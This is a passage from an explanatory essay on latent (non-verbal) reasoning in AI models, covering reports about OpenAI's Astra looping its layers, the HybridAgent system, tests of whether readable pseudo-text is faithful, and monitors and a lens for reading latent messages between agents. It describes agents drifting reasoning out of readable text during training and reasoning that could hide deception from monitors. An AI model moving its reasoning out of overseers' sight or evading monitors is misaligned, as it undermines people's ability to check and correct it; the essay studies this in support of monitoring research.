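### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

Astra was also the subject of a public dispute about latent reasoning in a commercial model. On 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance would also make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication the technique was "recurrent depth", another name for looping a model's layers.

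OpenAI itself has confirmed less. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra loops its layers, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to this reply. The closest thing to a confirmation is Kahn's report that Pachocki and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Neither account specifies how many loops there are or which layers repeat. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, based on Pachocki's figure.

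Whatever the number, the reported technique differs from RecursiveMAS. It repeats layers inside one model, which still writes a token after each set of loops. RecursiveMAS runs for hundreds of steps across several models without writing any tokens, so it departs much further from readable reasoning, though its models are far weaker.

Several safety researchers were still alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute had helped write the 2025 position paper.

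Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, objects that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as a larger model would, and doesn't suppress a chain of thought. At equal depth this seems right, because a 32-layer model that runs twice has no more room for hidden reasoning than a 64-layer model that runs once. But Greenblatt points out that Pachocki's figure is also consistent with a "dial", absent from ordinary models, that OpenAI has set low and could turn up later. It is unclear how far anyone could usefully turn it up. The 3.5-billion-parameter model by Geiping and colleagues trained with 32 loops on average, while Loopie, which the essay describes as the largest looped model before Astra, has 20 billion parameters and uses two loops.

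OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but that assurance covers only the control. OpenAI also reports that this control increased along with Astra's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning, and extra depth is one way for a model to do more computation between words. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. After the release, Greenblatt wrote that Astra appeared to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head" (quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026).

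Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, credits this ability to better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. He also writes that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that this reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. He describes the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring as "progressively diminishing". All three causes could operate without looping. Testing Astra with different numbers of loops would show how much looping adds, but OpenAI reports no such results in these documents.

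### An agent that thinks in vectors and acts in text

Jiaru Zou, who led the RecursiveMAS project, also led a later project that keeps part of the reasoning readable. In October, *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced HybridAgent, a single agent that switches between text and latent steps. The researchers built it from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

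HybridAgent writes in text until it produces a special token that starts latent mode. A link with the same formula as RecursiveMAS's inner link then feeds each hidden state back as input. The agent returns to text when the link's output is closer to the embedding of a closing token than to any other token's embedding. It always writes its tool calls and final answers in text.

The researchers retrained the language models too, instead of leaving them frozen. They started from 54,000 written examples and had other language models choose which steps to make latent. Another model then checked that the visible text was still enough to follow the agent's decisions, and restored the written steps where it wasn't.

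HybridAgent also addresses the mismatch between training and use that Seddik and Fard describe in RecursiveMAS, by training on vectors from its own link. This final stage of supervised training raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score on MATH500 from 73.8% to 84.2%, which suggests that the mismatch may be lowering RecursiveMAS's accuracy as well.

Zou, Qi and colleagues report that HybridAgent was 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text-only agents. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the largest version scored 88.2% on MATH500, against 87.4% for the best text agent of the same size. On WebWalker, a test of web research, it scored 49.5% against 40.5%.

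During reinforcement learning, the agent moved more and more of its reasoning into latent mode, although the reward favoured neither mode. People who want to preserve readable reasoning worry about this kind of drift. The researchers had marked important steps to stay in text, but the later reward included nothing to keep them there.

### How far the readable version is faithful

To make a latent thought readable, the researchers replace each vector from the link with the token whose embedding is closest in direction. They call the resulting string of words pseudo-text and judge it by two measures on 200 questions. The first is the average cosine similarity between the vectors and their nearest tokens, which they call a geometric proxy for readability. The second compares how many words the pseudo-text shares with its own question and with other questions from the same task.

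Neither measure tests whether the words reflect the reasoning. An agent that merely repeated the question would do well on both. The researchers' experiments on MATH500, in which they altered the vectors while the agent was working, are more informative. The scores are in percent:

| Change to the latent steps | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Nearest token's embedding in place of each vector | 82.6 | 87.2 |
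| No latent mode | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Vectors from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

Giving HybridAgent vectors from another problem is similar to the swap that Zhang and Emu made in LatentMAS, a test that RecursiveMAS still lacks. The effect was very large, so HybridAgent clearly uses what its vectors contain. The drop was much larger than the one from blocking latent mode, so most of the damage came from the wrong content misleading the agent, and only a small part from losing the right content.

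The nearest-token test is the best evidence that the pseudo-text is faithful. When the agent had to continue from the readable words alone, it lost only one or two points, within the normal variation between runs. For these problems, the agent hardly needed any other information the vectors may have held.

But the latent thoughts are readable because they are already close to words, which casts doubt on the idea that the agent thinks beyond language. Replacing a vector moved it by only about 20% of its length, a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Training pushes the vectors towards words by teaching the link to reproduce the embeddings of written reasoning. A system whose vectors carried much more than words might be more capable, but this method would miss more of what it was doing.

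The researchers also tested how well a monitor could predict whether an agent's answer was right when it saw only the visible text and not the latent parts. They used 560 maths problems and a score where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. A weak monitor scored 0.860 on the largest HybridAgent and 0.818 on a text agent of the same size. A stronger monitor scored 0.989 and 0.990 respectively, though it could probably solve many of the problems itself.

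The visible text still helped reveal mistakes in maths, but the tests didn't show whether it would reveal deception, because none of them gave the agent anything to conceal. The researchers could test this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the pseudo-text mentions it when the hint changes the answer, as OpenAI does with written reasoning.

Zou, Qi and colleagues present it as an advantage that only the company running the agent could read the latent reasoning, since customers would then have no text to copy. The company could still monitor everything, but outside researchers would depend on it for access, as they already do where companies hide the chain of thought.

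### Reading latent messages between agents

The nearest-token method uses only the vector that a link produces. In 2026, Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way to look inside a model's layers. For every word in the vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Comparing the model's current activity with these patterns gives a list of words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever does. Anthropic calls what the lens picks up the J-space. Applying the lens to successive layers shows how the list changes as the model works.

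Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of AI models, illustrates the idea with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Answering it requires first thinking of a spider. An open Qwen model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, so it has to take that step internally. The lens is meant to find unspoken words like "spider" in this example.

No published study appears to have tried the J-lens on latent messages between agents. The closest work is a simpler test by Seddik and Fard, who compared RecursiveMAS's messages with the receiver's vocabulary and found that their additional losses made the messages reflect more of the sender's output. Trying the lens should be feasible because RecursiveMAS uses open models and a researcher can record every vector. Each model needs its own lens, so the Scaled system would need three. In the case of the mechanic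 with organophosphate poisoning, a researcher could then apply the critic's lens while the critic processes the planner's vectors and check whether the lens shows a word such as "pesticide".

The result might be hard to trust at first. A lens that works on ordinary text may fail on vectors from a link, which can be unlike anything the model processed in its original training. A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related, so the lists might be similar whether a planner's reasoning pointed to poisoning or ruled it out.

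The nearest-token method would be even easier to try. In the released code, a monitor could read each message in the sender's vocabulary after the inner link has moved it towards token embeddings and before it reaches the outer link. Reading the message after the outer link is less likely to work, because that link was trained only on the final answer and not to keep its output close to words.
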